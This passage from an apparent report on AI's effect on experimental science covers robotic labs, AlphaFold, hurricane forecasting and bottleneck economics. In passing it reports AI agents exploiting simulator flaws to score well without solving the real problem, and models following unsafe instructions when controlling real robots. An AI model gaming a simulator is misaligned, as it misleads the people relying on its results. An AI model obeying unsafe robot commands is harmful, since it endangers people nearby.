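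In the main demonstration, the AI tested 48 recipes for quantum dots in duplicate. It sent 236 commands to a liquid-handling robot, then had a robotic arm carry the plate to a sealing machine and on to an instrument that measured the dots' glow. A person approved the plan beforehand, and the starting solutions were prepared by hand.

Loading a chemical analyser designed for human users was harder. The arm had to release a spring-loaded catch, pull out a drawer, work out how far it had opened and put a plate into a holder with less than a millimetre to spare. Cameras weren't enough for fine insertion, which worked only once the arm could sense force. The AI also took too long to think between movements to keep up with the chemistry, so it saved each successful sequence as an ordinary program. The program runs without the AI and calls on it again if something unexpected happens.

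These programs show that AI can acquire some bodily skills. Where a person would feel that a plate had slid into place, the program uses a force reading and a rule about what to do next. The AI worked out the method by trial and error, then wrote it down. In another test, it identified that a stirring device needed a holder, designed one, printed it on a 3D printer and had a robot arm install it.

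But people were involved throughout. In one test, an operator had to help because the cameras couldn't show how deep a needle should go. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the AI couldn't tell whether a step had worked. AI agents also had disagreements that continued until a person intervened. Robots passed racks between workstations and took samples up in a lift only in simulation.

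### What people still do by hand

The table gives a rough picture of ordinary practice in late 2026, so isolated demonstrations of a robot doing a job don't count.

| Bench task | Who usually does it | What makes it hard for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Moving liquids between standard plates | Robots, where a laboratory has them | Thick or unstable liquids |
| Mixing, heating and scanning powders | People, except in laboratories like A-Lab | Spills and jams |
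| Loading instruments designed for people | People | Tight gaps and judging contact by touch |
| Repairs and clearing up after faults | People | Each fault can be different |
| Surgery on animals and work with delicate tissue | People | Every body differs, and a mistake can't be undone |
| Building one-off apparatus | People | Nothing repeats |
| Fieldwork | People, with some help from vehicles | Surroundings that nobody has arranged |

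Surgery shows why a clever robot might not be enough. The neuroscientist in *Beyond the Desk* who implants devices in rats' brains has put months of training into each animal, so a robot can't learn by failing 500 times on them, as it could with grease on a sapphire crystal. Engineers can still build a machine for a single operation. Neuralink, which makes brain implants, has a surgical robot that inserts its fine electrode threads, but that robot would be no use to a laboratory that needs a different operation.

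Robots can already do some fieldwork when the job is to travel and measure. Xu and colleagues note that the Perseverance rover on Mars drove about 90% of 32.1 kilometres using its self-driving system, and that one of its instruments spends longer on spots it identifies as interesting. These abilities are far short of what a robot would need to improvise equipment on a volcano, as the roboticist in *Beyond the Desk* did.

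Repairs keep people involved even in the most automated laboratories. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night at A-Lab, the robots stop and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed through the laboratory's cameras. In the early days, Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. A-Lab now repeats its loop about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, so the interruptions are more a nuisance than a serious objection to automation, but somebody still has to know how the laboratory works.

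### Will laboratory work follow within a few years?

Whether automating an experiment is worthwhile depends largely on how often a laboratory will repeat it:

runs needed to break even = hours of engineering ÷ hours of work saved per run

Suppose an engineer needs 400 hours to automate a procedure that takes a person four hours. The laboratory would have to run it 100 times to recover that time. A drug-screening company would easily run it that often, but a doctoral student who expects to run it ten times would save time by doing it by hand. If AI reduced the engineering to 20 hours, the student would recover the time after five runs.

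People who expect laboratories to automate quickly are assuming that the engineering time will fall like this. "I don't think people know what's about to hit them," Ceder told Sisson. Smith and colleagues predict that autonomous laboratories will increasingly replace traditional laboratory work "just a few years out". They work for OpenAI and Ginkgo, which sell the models and the robots, so their prediction should be treated with some caution.

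The prediction is worth taking seriously because the robot arms, liquid handlers and measuring instruments are already on sale, and AI agents have been improving quickly at much of the work that remains. That work includes writing software to connect the machines, planning movements, and testing and fixing the result. On this view, a shortage of programmers largely explains why robots don't do more bench work. In the Ginkgo study, GPT-5 had to choose mixtures within a program that the company's staff had written. About nine months after the study appeared, GPT-6 Astra was writing its own robot programs.

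The opposing view is that automating each laboratory is a separate engineering project. Liquid-handling robots have existed for decades, yet most bench work is still manual, so a lack of machines can't be the only obstacle. Wu and colleagues note that changing the experiment in an automated laboratory often means modifying and reconnecting the hardware. Bai and colleagues add that such changes often depend on tacit knowledge, and that moving equipment can make a working procedure unreliable. A skill that the AI has learned in one laboratory also needs to be tested again in the next.

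Better software doesn't remove all of this. An AI can only correct mistakes its instruments let it detect, and many laboratories would need new sensors before it could tell that a drawer had stuck or a liquid had gone cloudy. Somebody also has to keep the robots from doing harm. Bai and colleagues put limits on speed and force outside the AI's control, citing tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions.

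The sceptics are right about the present, and robots still won't soon replace hands in most bench work, but they are already starting to in some of it. Within a few years, robots could take over experiments that consist of moving liquids between plates, or mixing and heating powders, in laboratories that can afford them, perhaps before AI takes over theoretical work that only an expert can judge. People seem likely to keep doing animal surgery and building one-off apparatus for considerably longer, because few laboratories repeat the same job often enough to justify the cost of engineering a robot for it.

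Researchers could settle much of the argument by measuring how many hours of expert time it takes to get an automated laboratory to do an experiment it wasn't built for. Bai and colleagues haven't measured this yet, but they say the next step is to find out whether each round of self-building leaves less work for the engineers.

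## Predicting a result instead of measuring it: protein structures

Instead of using robots to do laboratory work without human hands, scientists can sometimes predict a result from earlier measurements and skip the experiment. The argument's fourth premise would fail if predictions became good enough to do this in much of experimental science. AI predictions can already replace some measurements of protein shapes.

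### What it takes to measure a protein

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA and know hundreds of millions of these sequences. Finding the shape is much harder. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost of one structure at around $100,000 or more and the time at months to years.

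In X-ray crystallography, the most common method of measuring a protein's structure, biologists purify the protein, grow it into a crystal and work out where its atoms are from the pattern in which it scatters X-rays. The pattern shows how strong each scattered wave is but not how its peaks line up with those of the other waves. Biologists usually estimate this alignment from the known structure of a similar protein, which is called molecular replacement.

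In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice and combine hundreds of thousands of images into a three-dimensional map. This works well for large proteins that won't form crystals. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) gives distances between atoms in a dissolved protein and can show how the protein moves, but it only works for fairly small proteins.

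Most attempts to measure a protein's structure fail. An American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 published structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it chose (Mohnen and Gans, 2026, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*).

A computer can't find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, trying them all would take 10³⁴ seconds, which is more than 10¹⁶ times the age of the universe. Yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

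### How AlphaFold learned to predict shapes

Since the early 1970s, biologists have deposited the structures they measure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Since the 1990s, they have had to do so to publish. The archive now holds about 250,000 entries.

Google DeepMind trained its AlphaFold models on these structures and on the sequences of related proteins from many species. Related sequences contain clues to a protein's shape because evolution tends to preserve it. For example, a positively charged amino acid at position 12 might touch a negatively charged one at position 80. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two repel each other, and the protein may not work properly until position 80 becomes positive. If these two positions change together in many species, they probably touch in the folded protein.

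The test was a contest called CASP, which John Moult and other computational biologists started in 1994. Every two years, teams predict structures that experimenters have measured but not yet released. The main score compares each prediction with the measurement:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

Here P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. A prediction with 70% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score about 89. The assessors regarded a prediction that scored 90 as being as accurate as an experiment.

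Until 2016 the winning team's average score in the prediction contest was rarely above 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. In July 2021 DeepMind released the program's code and 365,000 predicted structures. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's public *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now has more than 260 million predictions, about 2,000 for every distinct structure that biologists have measured. Measuring all 260 million structures at $100,000 each would cost $26 trillion, so most of the predictions are for proteins whose structures nobody was ever going to measure.

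Newer systems predict more than the shape of a single protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that DeepMind launched, announced a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes ESMFold2, an open-source tool whose atlas of predictions greatly enlarges the known range of proteins.

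### Did biologists stop measuring?

IUCr's *Whither structural biologists?* reports that some students on a crystallography course in 2021 began to question their choice of career when news of the AlphaFold database arrived during the course.

But biologists went on measuring protein structures after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, and found that biologists deposited them at the same rate after the release as before, or slightly faster. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of that period came from data collected after the release, so biologists weren't just finishing old projects. Journals, including *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*, went on publishing the results at about the same rate.

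AlphaFold's predictions made protein structures easier to measure. Molecular replacement needs a similar structure to start from, and a predicted one will often do. Before AlphaFold's release, biologists used the method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no close measured relative than for proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points. Among the molecular-replacement structures that had no close relative and named a starting model, over half had started from an AlphaFold prediction.

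Another reason is that the predictions can be wrong. Thomas Terwilliger, who compared predictions with measurements, is quoted by Berkeley Lab as saying that about 10% of AlphaFold's most confident predictions have "very substantial errors". Those parts of a predicted structure are no use for detailed work such as designing a drug. AlphaFold 2 also does not account for other molecules attached to the protein or for conditions such as acidity, which can change the protein's shape.

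Structural biologists may also keep measuring structures because they prefer the work they trained for, whether or not anyone still needs it. Hill and Stein think the steady flow of papers in good journals counts against this, but that is weak evidence because the reviewers are often structural biologists too. Their data also stop just before AlphaFold 3 came out, so they can't show whether newer systems have led biologists to measure fewer structures.

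### Harder targets or familiar ones?

Hill and Stein found that biologists hardly shifted toward the proteins AlphaFold predicts badly. One would expect a larger shift if AlphaFold had taken over the easy proteins. Its average confidence in the proteins that biologists chose to measure fell by one point, compared with a typical spread of more than ten. Hill and Stein report that another economist, Qian, compared proteins within narrow classes and did find biologists moving away from the best-predicted ones.

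Mohnen and Gans found a shift in the other direction when they compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. For a protein predicted with high confidence throughout, AlphaFold raised the number of deposits by 41%, and the number of follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive by 64%. The number of first structures for previously unmeasured proteins didn't rise. Biologists more often measured familiar proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, and less often found new kinds of fold.

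These increases don't contradict Hill and Stein's flat total, because they come from comparing well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones, and effort could have shifted between the two groups. A third study is harder to reconcile. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) followed 245,396 structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2's release. Because it tracks the field over time, both results could hold if biologists would otherwise have turned away from novel proteins even faster. For now, there is good evidence that biologists didn't do less measuring, but conflicting evidence about where their effort went. The best guess is that they moved to harder questions more than to harder proteins.

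Outside structural biology, the predictions created work for experimenters. Hill and Stein estimate that the number of papers on proteins without a measured structure rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers on proteins with one, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. In one case, the biochemist Andrea Pauli was studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her team knew that one protein on the egg was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known protein, Tmem81, suggested that it formed a group with two other sperm proteins, and that this group was responsible for the recognition. The team's later experiments supported this. Early tests of possible drugs, however, didn't shift towards the proteins with newly predicted structures.

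### Who lost their role?

These studies count structures and papers, which are only an indirect measure of jobs. They suggest that experimenters kept their role in discovery, though AlphaFold didn't help them all equally. According to Hill and Stein, a study by Yu found that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, which widened the citation gap between them and their colleagues. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found that AlphaFold helped researchers at lower-ranked universities publish in top journals.

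AlphaFold competed more directly with the computational biologists who had spent decades writing prediction programs. Life scientists who ran laboratories in that field responded to the first version, in 2018, by hiring more computer scientists, according to a study by Cavalli that Hill and Stein cite. Greener (2025) writes that CASP struggled for funding until Google gave it a reprieve, and that companies have built up biological research groups and sometimes later laid them off.

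In August 2026, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. Its members moved to other Google projects, to Isomorphic Labs or out of the company, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, announced that he was going to Anthropic. So if AlphaFold displaced anyone from discovery, it was mostly people who worked at computers, who are usually the first to be displaced within a field.

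### What made the prediction possible

Protein folding suited AI prediction for three reasons. The roughly 130,000 distinct structures in the archive are public and in a standard form, and at $100,000 each they represent about $13 billion of laboratory work. The target was also precise, since a prediction is a list of positions that a program can compare with the measured ones. And because CASP kept its answers secret, no team could mislead itself or others about how accurate its predictions were. Moult told Randolph that DeepMind chose the problem because it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded.

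Hurricane forecasting meets the same conditions. In August 2026 *Nature* published a paper on a DeepMind model whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 storms. The target is precise, namely where the storm will be and how strong at a given hour, and every new storm provides a blind test of the forecasts within days.

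Older models solve the equations for air movement and heat, while the AI model finds patterns in past weather. Its grid squares are 28 by 28 kilometres, much coarser than specialists thought necessary to forecast a storm's strength well. DeepMind says it is still an open question why this works. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) quotes Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, as saying that not knowing why the model is right makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable".

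By early September, the model had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by up to 30% at five days (Lowry 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). On storm strength, it only matched the official forecasts, and the center's own method of blending several models did better. AI weather models tend to underestimate how strong a storm will get, according to *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues 2026).

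In hurricane forecasting, AI replaces a calculation rather than a measurement, since nobody can measure next week's weather. The model still needs today's measurements to start from, and it learned from a weather record that physics-based models had helped to build. Dan Brown, who heads operations at the hurricane center, makes that last point in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

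The center's forecasters still write the official forecast. They use live data from aircraft and satellites to decide which models to trust for a given storm. They also smooth out sudden jumps between model runs, because officials can't reverse an evacuation every six hours. Lowry notes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency. A more accurate model therefore wouldn't remove this part of the forecasters' role, which depends on what the public needs from a forecast.

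### Where the conditions are missing

Predicting how proteins move is closely related to the problem that AlphaFold solved, but there is much less data for it. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, whereas a crystal usually holds a protein in one shape, so the archive contains mostly static structures. ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026) explains that AlphaFold tends to predict only the dominant shape of a protein that has several.

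Suppose an enzyme is closed 99% of the time and open 1% of the time, and a drug can enter only when it is open. A model that predicts the closed shape perfectly would score very well and be useless for designing the drug. To do better, it has to get the balance between the shapes right, which depends on their difference in energy:

energy difference = R × T × ln(time closed ÷ time open)

R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature, a ratio of 99 to 1 corresponds to about 11 kilojoules per mole, roughly the strength of one or two of the hydrogen bonds that hold a protein together. A protein has hundreds of these bonds, so a small error in the total can reverse the answer. No archive of measured balances is comparable to the Protein Data Bank. Mohnen and Gans add that motion, unlike folding, cannot be stated cleanly as a computational problem.

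AlphaFold 2 also handles mutations poorly, for a related reason. It often predicts nearly the same shape for a healthy protein and for a version with one amino acid changed, even when the change stops the real protein from folding. It bases its prediction on a large set of related sequences, so changing one amino acid in one of them has little effect. AlphaMissense, a later DeepMind model, estimates how likely a mutation is to cause disease, but doesn't predict how the mutation changes the protein's shape.

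Whole cells are further still from meeting the conditions. A cell has thousands of kinds of protein, and its response to a drug depends on its type, its age and what it has been growing in. Laboratories use different cells and methods, so their results are hard to pool. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) says the large gaps AI had not filled were proteins inside living cells and proteins changing over time. Moult told Randolph in 2026 that changing shapes and the binding of other molecules "certainly aren't fully solved yet".

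| What to predict | Records to learn from | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| A protein's main shape | About 250,000 entries in one public archive | Each atom's position |
| A hurricane's track | Decades of global weather data and almost 5,000 storms | The storm's position at a given hour |
| A protein's motion | Mostly snapshots | Several shapes and how often each occurs |
| A cell's response to a drug | Many experiments, done in different ways | Depends on what somebody chose to measure |

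### Moving the line between theory and experiment

With AlphaFold, a biologist or an AI agent can predict a protein's structure without a laboratory experiment. The fourth premise is therefore already false for some questions in experimental fields. It still holds for structural biology as a whole, because there is plenty left to measure and the predictions have made much of that work easier.

Predictions like AlphaFold's depend on many earlier measurements of similar things, so AI can more easily enter a field that shares its data well. Structural biologists spent five decades building an archive of protein structures that has made some new measurements unnecessary. Other experimental fields may build comparable archives faster if automated laboratories record their results in a standard form.

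The process could also slow itself down, because today's measurements are the training data for the next systems. Mohnen and Gans found that biologists were depositing fewer structures of new kinds. Each laboratory has good reasons to study a protein that AlphaFold already predicts well, but if most of them do, later models will have little data on the proteins least like those already measured.

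## Bottlenecks: what faster theory does to the demand for experiments

Benjamin Jones points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AlphaFold greatly sped up one step of drug design without making drug design as a whole much faster. Researchers still have to test each possible drug on cells, animals and people. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary step in a process, and it limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. If AI speeds up theoretical work much more than experimental work, experiments could become the bottleneck for whole sciences, and the people who can run them could become more valuable.

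### How much faster a whole field gets

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a machine gains when only part of it gets faster. It works for research too:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster those tasks become. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of them theory. If AI does the theory ten times as fast, those 90 days become 9 and the project takes 19 days, about 5.3 times as fast as before. If only 40 of the 100 days are theory, the project still takes 64 days, about 1.6 times as fast.

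| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, that the mix of work stays the same and that AI creates no new work. If people had to spend ten days checking the AI's theory in the 90% project, the speed-up would fall from 5.3 to 3.4.

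Measured values of p are hard to find, because surveys tend to count research as a single activity. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, collected data from 29 institutions between 2015 and 2018. Basic-science faculty reported 32 to 35 hours of research a week, a little over 60% of their working time. The data don't show how many of those hours they spent at the bench.

This section therefore relies on the hypothetical week from the start of the report. The cell biologist spends 13 of 30 research hours away from the bench, so p is about 0.43. AI that did this desk work ten times as fast would speed up the biologist's research by a factor of 1.6, and even infinitely fast AI would raise that factor only to about 1.8. The mathematician, who has no bench work, would work ten times as fast.

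Working hours also leave out time spent waiting. Suppose a project needs 12 experiments, each designed from the result of the previous one, and the cells take two weeks to grow each time. The project will take at least 24 weeks, however clever the designer is. More AI could run many such projects in parallel if there were enough incubators, but none would finish sooner.

### Weak links

Economists call a similar idea weak links. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones build on William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries that quickly become more productive, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones take up more of it. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their scenarios, machines eventually do almost every task, but workers still earn about two-thirds of national income because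 the few tasks left to them are indispensable and what machines make has become cheap.

A simple model shows how this could work in a science that needs theory and experiment equally. Let its output be the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number:

output = 2 ÷ (1/theory + 1/experiment)

If both start at 1, output is 1. If theory grows a hundredfold and experiment stays fixed, output is 2 ÷ 1.01, or 1.98, so it doesn't quite double. (Amdahl's formula gives the same answer when p is 0.5 and k is 100.)

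Economists usually assume that each input earns what an extra unit of it would add to output. In this model that gives:

theory's share of the returns = (1/theory) ÷ (1/theory + 1/experiment)

Theory's share of output falls from a half to 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 1%. Output nearly doubles and experiment gets the other 99%, so the total return to experiment almost quadruples, from 0.5 to 1.96. The total return to theory falls from 0.5 to 0.02, although there is a hundred times as much of it. On these assumptions, faster theory raises the demand for experimenters relative to their supply, and they are better paid.

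The result depends on several assumptions:

- Theory and experiment can't easily replace each other.
- Nobody can supply more experiments.
- Funders pay as much for each discovery as they did before.
- Pay follows what each kind of work adds.

The second assumption is too strict for most sciences, which can hire people and buy equipment. Suppose instead that AI cuts the cost of theory by a factor of 100, and the field can divide a fixed budget between theory and experiments as it likes.

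| | Before AI | A hundred times the theory, same experiments | Theory 100 times as cheap, budget free to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of theory | 1 | 100 | 18 |
| Amount of experiment | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Output | 1 | 1.98 | 3.3 |
| Theory's share of the returns | 50% | 1% | 9% |

When the field can move its money, output more than triples, and experimenters mainly become more numerous rather than better paid. Mobility also matters in the wider economy. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), which makes projections for 65 American industries, finds that slow industries hold back growth only a little if workers and capital can move freely between industries. Scientists can't move so freely, since a string theorist, for example, would need years of training to operate on a rat's brain.

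Benjamin Jones's model also assumes a fixed research budget. About two-thirds of research and development spending goes on people, and the rest on machines, buildings and materials. Assuming bottlenecks as strong as in the harmonic mean, he calculates that progress would be 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely good at everything they already do in research. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, and the other half still needed equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

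Taking over people's tasks makes a much bigger difference. An infinitely capable AI could speed up progress by at most a factor of 4 if it took over a quarter of them, but by as much as 225 if it took over 90%. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He therefore expects very capable AI to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics.

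As evidence of how strong bottlenecks are in real research, Jones cites a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. It covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that the typical field behaves roughly like a harmonic mean. But the study measured how results depend on the mix of people in a team, and a mix of people and machines might behave differently.

The history of computing is more direct evidence. Jones says one large matrix calculation that his computer finishes in a minute would take him his whole lifetime by hand, but economists don't understand the economy thousands of times better than they used to. After decades of faster computers, people still do a large share of the important research tasks in particle physics, partly because new tools can create new work.

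This doesn't show that the remaining bottleneck is experimental, though. In the same example, Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, emphasises that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. These are theoretical decisions, so theorists who choose problems well could be as scarce as skilled experimenters.

### Beam time, telescope nights and volunteers

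In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) thinks that if AI did nearly every computer-based task better, faster and more cheaply than people, the scarce things in science would be good choices of question, access to the physical world, evidence strong enough to support a claim, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions.

Work that needs no physical access can already move very fast. The degree–diameter problem is to find the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and can be reached from any other in a limited number of steps. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of those limits. By 7 October 2026, its log listed 192 new records for the year, covering 80 of the combinations. DeBardeleben notes that the log for earlier years is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove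 AI was responsible.

Faster theory doesn't give a telescope more observing time. Suppose a telescope has 300 usable nights a year and astronomers ask for 1,500. If AI helps them write ten times as many good proposals, they will ask for 15,000, and the share of requested nights they get will fall from one in five to one in fifty. A better choice of targets could still make each night more useful, but astronomers who miss an event that happens only once can't try again.

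Adding colliders is even harder. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that facilities such as the Large Hadron Collider take years to build and cost a lot to run, so AI systems with theories to test would compete for very expensive time.

Clinical trials have been a bottleneck for decades. After inflation, the cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, even though companies got much better at designing molecules on computers and screening them in large numbers. Drug researchers call this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A widely used estimate of the cost of a new drug is $2.6 billion.

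This looks like what the weak-link model predicts, although the trend has other causes, such as the need for each new drug to improve on a growing list of older ones. Tomašev and colleagues add that trials depend on a limited supply of volunteers. If AI designs drugs for narrower groups of patients, companies might take even longer to find enough people for each trial.

In all of these examples, something other than scientists may be scarce. If collider time is scarce, most of the benefit might go to whoever controls the collider. If volunteers are scarce, most of it might go to hospitals that can recruit them. Experimenters' pay would rise only where their skill is the bottleneck. DeBardeleben expects that even laboratories with automated equipment will need people who can tell whether an instrument is working normally and whether an odd result deserves attention. But an automated laboratory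 might need only a few of them.

### What limits a country of geniuses

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considered how far intelligence alone can speed up science. He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". An air force with no spare planes gains little from another pilot, and Amodei asks when extra intelligence would similarly stop helping. He lists five limits.

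One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments can take months, and studies of people can take years. Data may also be missing. Amodei doubts that superintelligent particle physicists would do drastically better with today's accelerator data, though they might build a bigger accelerator sooner. Some systems are also too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. The other two limits are human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials, and the laws of physics.

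Despite these limits, Amodei predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He doubts that the speed-up could reach a hundredfold, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum time.

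The evidence about overdue discoveries is suggestive but selective, because it's easy to see in hindsight that a successful idea was available earlier and much harder to count the equally clever ideas that experiments ruled out.

Goldschlag and Ozimek, of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, point out that the world has added a great many researchers in recent decades, yet productivity has grown slowly. That counts against the idea that a shortage of researchers holds science back, though adding ordinary researchers isn't the same as adding exceptional ones.

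In a reply to Amodei, Benjamin Jones uses a model in which even an unlimited supply of cheap AI geniuses won't make progress ten times as fast if computers can't do more than about half of the tasks that human researchers do now. But Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that runs experiments as well as thinking, by controlling robots or by telling people what to do. In Jones's terms, an AI that could run the experiments through robots would have taken over most of the tasks, and he agrees that progress could then speed up enormously. Telling people what to do wouldn't remove the bottleneck, because progress would still depend on how fast they could work.

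Amodei also expects AI to get around some limits by inventing new methods, such as a test on cells that replaces a test on animals. Jones's calculations hold the list of tasks fixed, so if Amodei is right, they probably understate AI's effect over decades.

Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. A reader commenting in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the website GreaterWrong, argues that human-like robots could run real-world experiments at least ten times as fast as people can. Robots might well speed up the handling of materials that much, but they can't make cells divide sooner.

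A similar argument is going on about the whole economy. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to the economists' belief in weak links. One of the papers in dispute, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), applies weak links to the production of ideas as well as goods. Its fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30%, believing that automation will come earlier than the economists assume.

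### Why the demand for experiments might not rise

AI could reduce the number of experiments a science needs by improving theory, so that each experiment is more likely to succeed. The harmonic mean only accounts for AI producing more theory. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, divide research into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a test and carrying it out, and multiply the productivities of the four stages. In their model, making one stage ten times as productive makes research as a whole ten times as productive, even if the other stages stay the same.

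Suppose a company tests 100 molecules to find one that works. If AI raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, the same 100 tests will find ten. A company that wants as many drugs as it can get will keep its laboratory busy, and might expand it, because each test is now worth more. A company that needs only one drug can stop after about ten tests and cut its laboratory staff. So the demand for experiments depends partly on how many discoveries somebody is willing to pay for.

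Better drugs would also need smaller trials. Amodei thinks many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so companies need a lot of patients to detect the benefit. A common rule of thumb for a trial that compares two groups is:

patients needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

A drug's effect size, d, is its average benefit divided by the typical spread between patients. A trial of a weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while a trial of a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs about 25. Quadrupling the effect size cuts the number of patients by a factor of 16.

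How much AI can improve the odds depends on a field's records. AlphaFold, the most successful example, hasn't so far reduced how much measuring structural biologists do.

Simulations can also replace some experiments. Climate scientists can't experiment on a second Earth, so they use simulated ones, and physicists looking for gravitational waves compare their signals with simulated signals. AI agents can write and run simulations quickly, so scientists will probably use many more of them. DeBardeleben expects this to make the remaining experiments more valuable, because simulations will have ruled out the weaker candidates and because people need real measurements to know when to trust a simulation. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score well without solving the real problem.

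Existing data can also leave the cause of a result unclear. Hospital records might show that patients who took a drug lived longer, but doctors may have given it mainly to healthier patients. However well AI analyses such records, it may be unable to determine which explanation is right, and a trial that assigns the drug at random can distinguish between them.

Experiments might also become cheaper, which would ease the shortage. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, so biologists now routinely make measurements that once needed an international project. Automated laboratories that mix liquids and powders could similarly cut costs in parts of chemistry and biology. As an experiment becomes more valuable, companies can earn more by automating it, so high pay for a particular bench skill might not last.

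Perhaps the biggest doubt is whether funders will spend more. In the harmonic-mean example, experiments become almost four times as valuable only if funders keep paying the same amount for each discovery, and so spend nearly twice as much in total. Public funders usually have fixed budgets, so they might instead take the extra discoveries without spending more.

The savings from cheaper theory may not pay for many more experiments. In a field that spends 10% of its budget on theory and the rest on experiments, cutting theory spending to zero would pay for only 11% more experiments. Savings on theorists' salaries wouldn't pay for a new particle collider, so physicists would still need governments to decide that the new theories are worth testing.

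## Scientists' jobs and training so far

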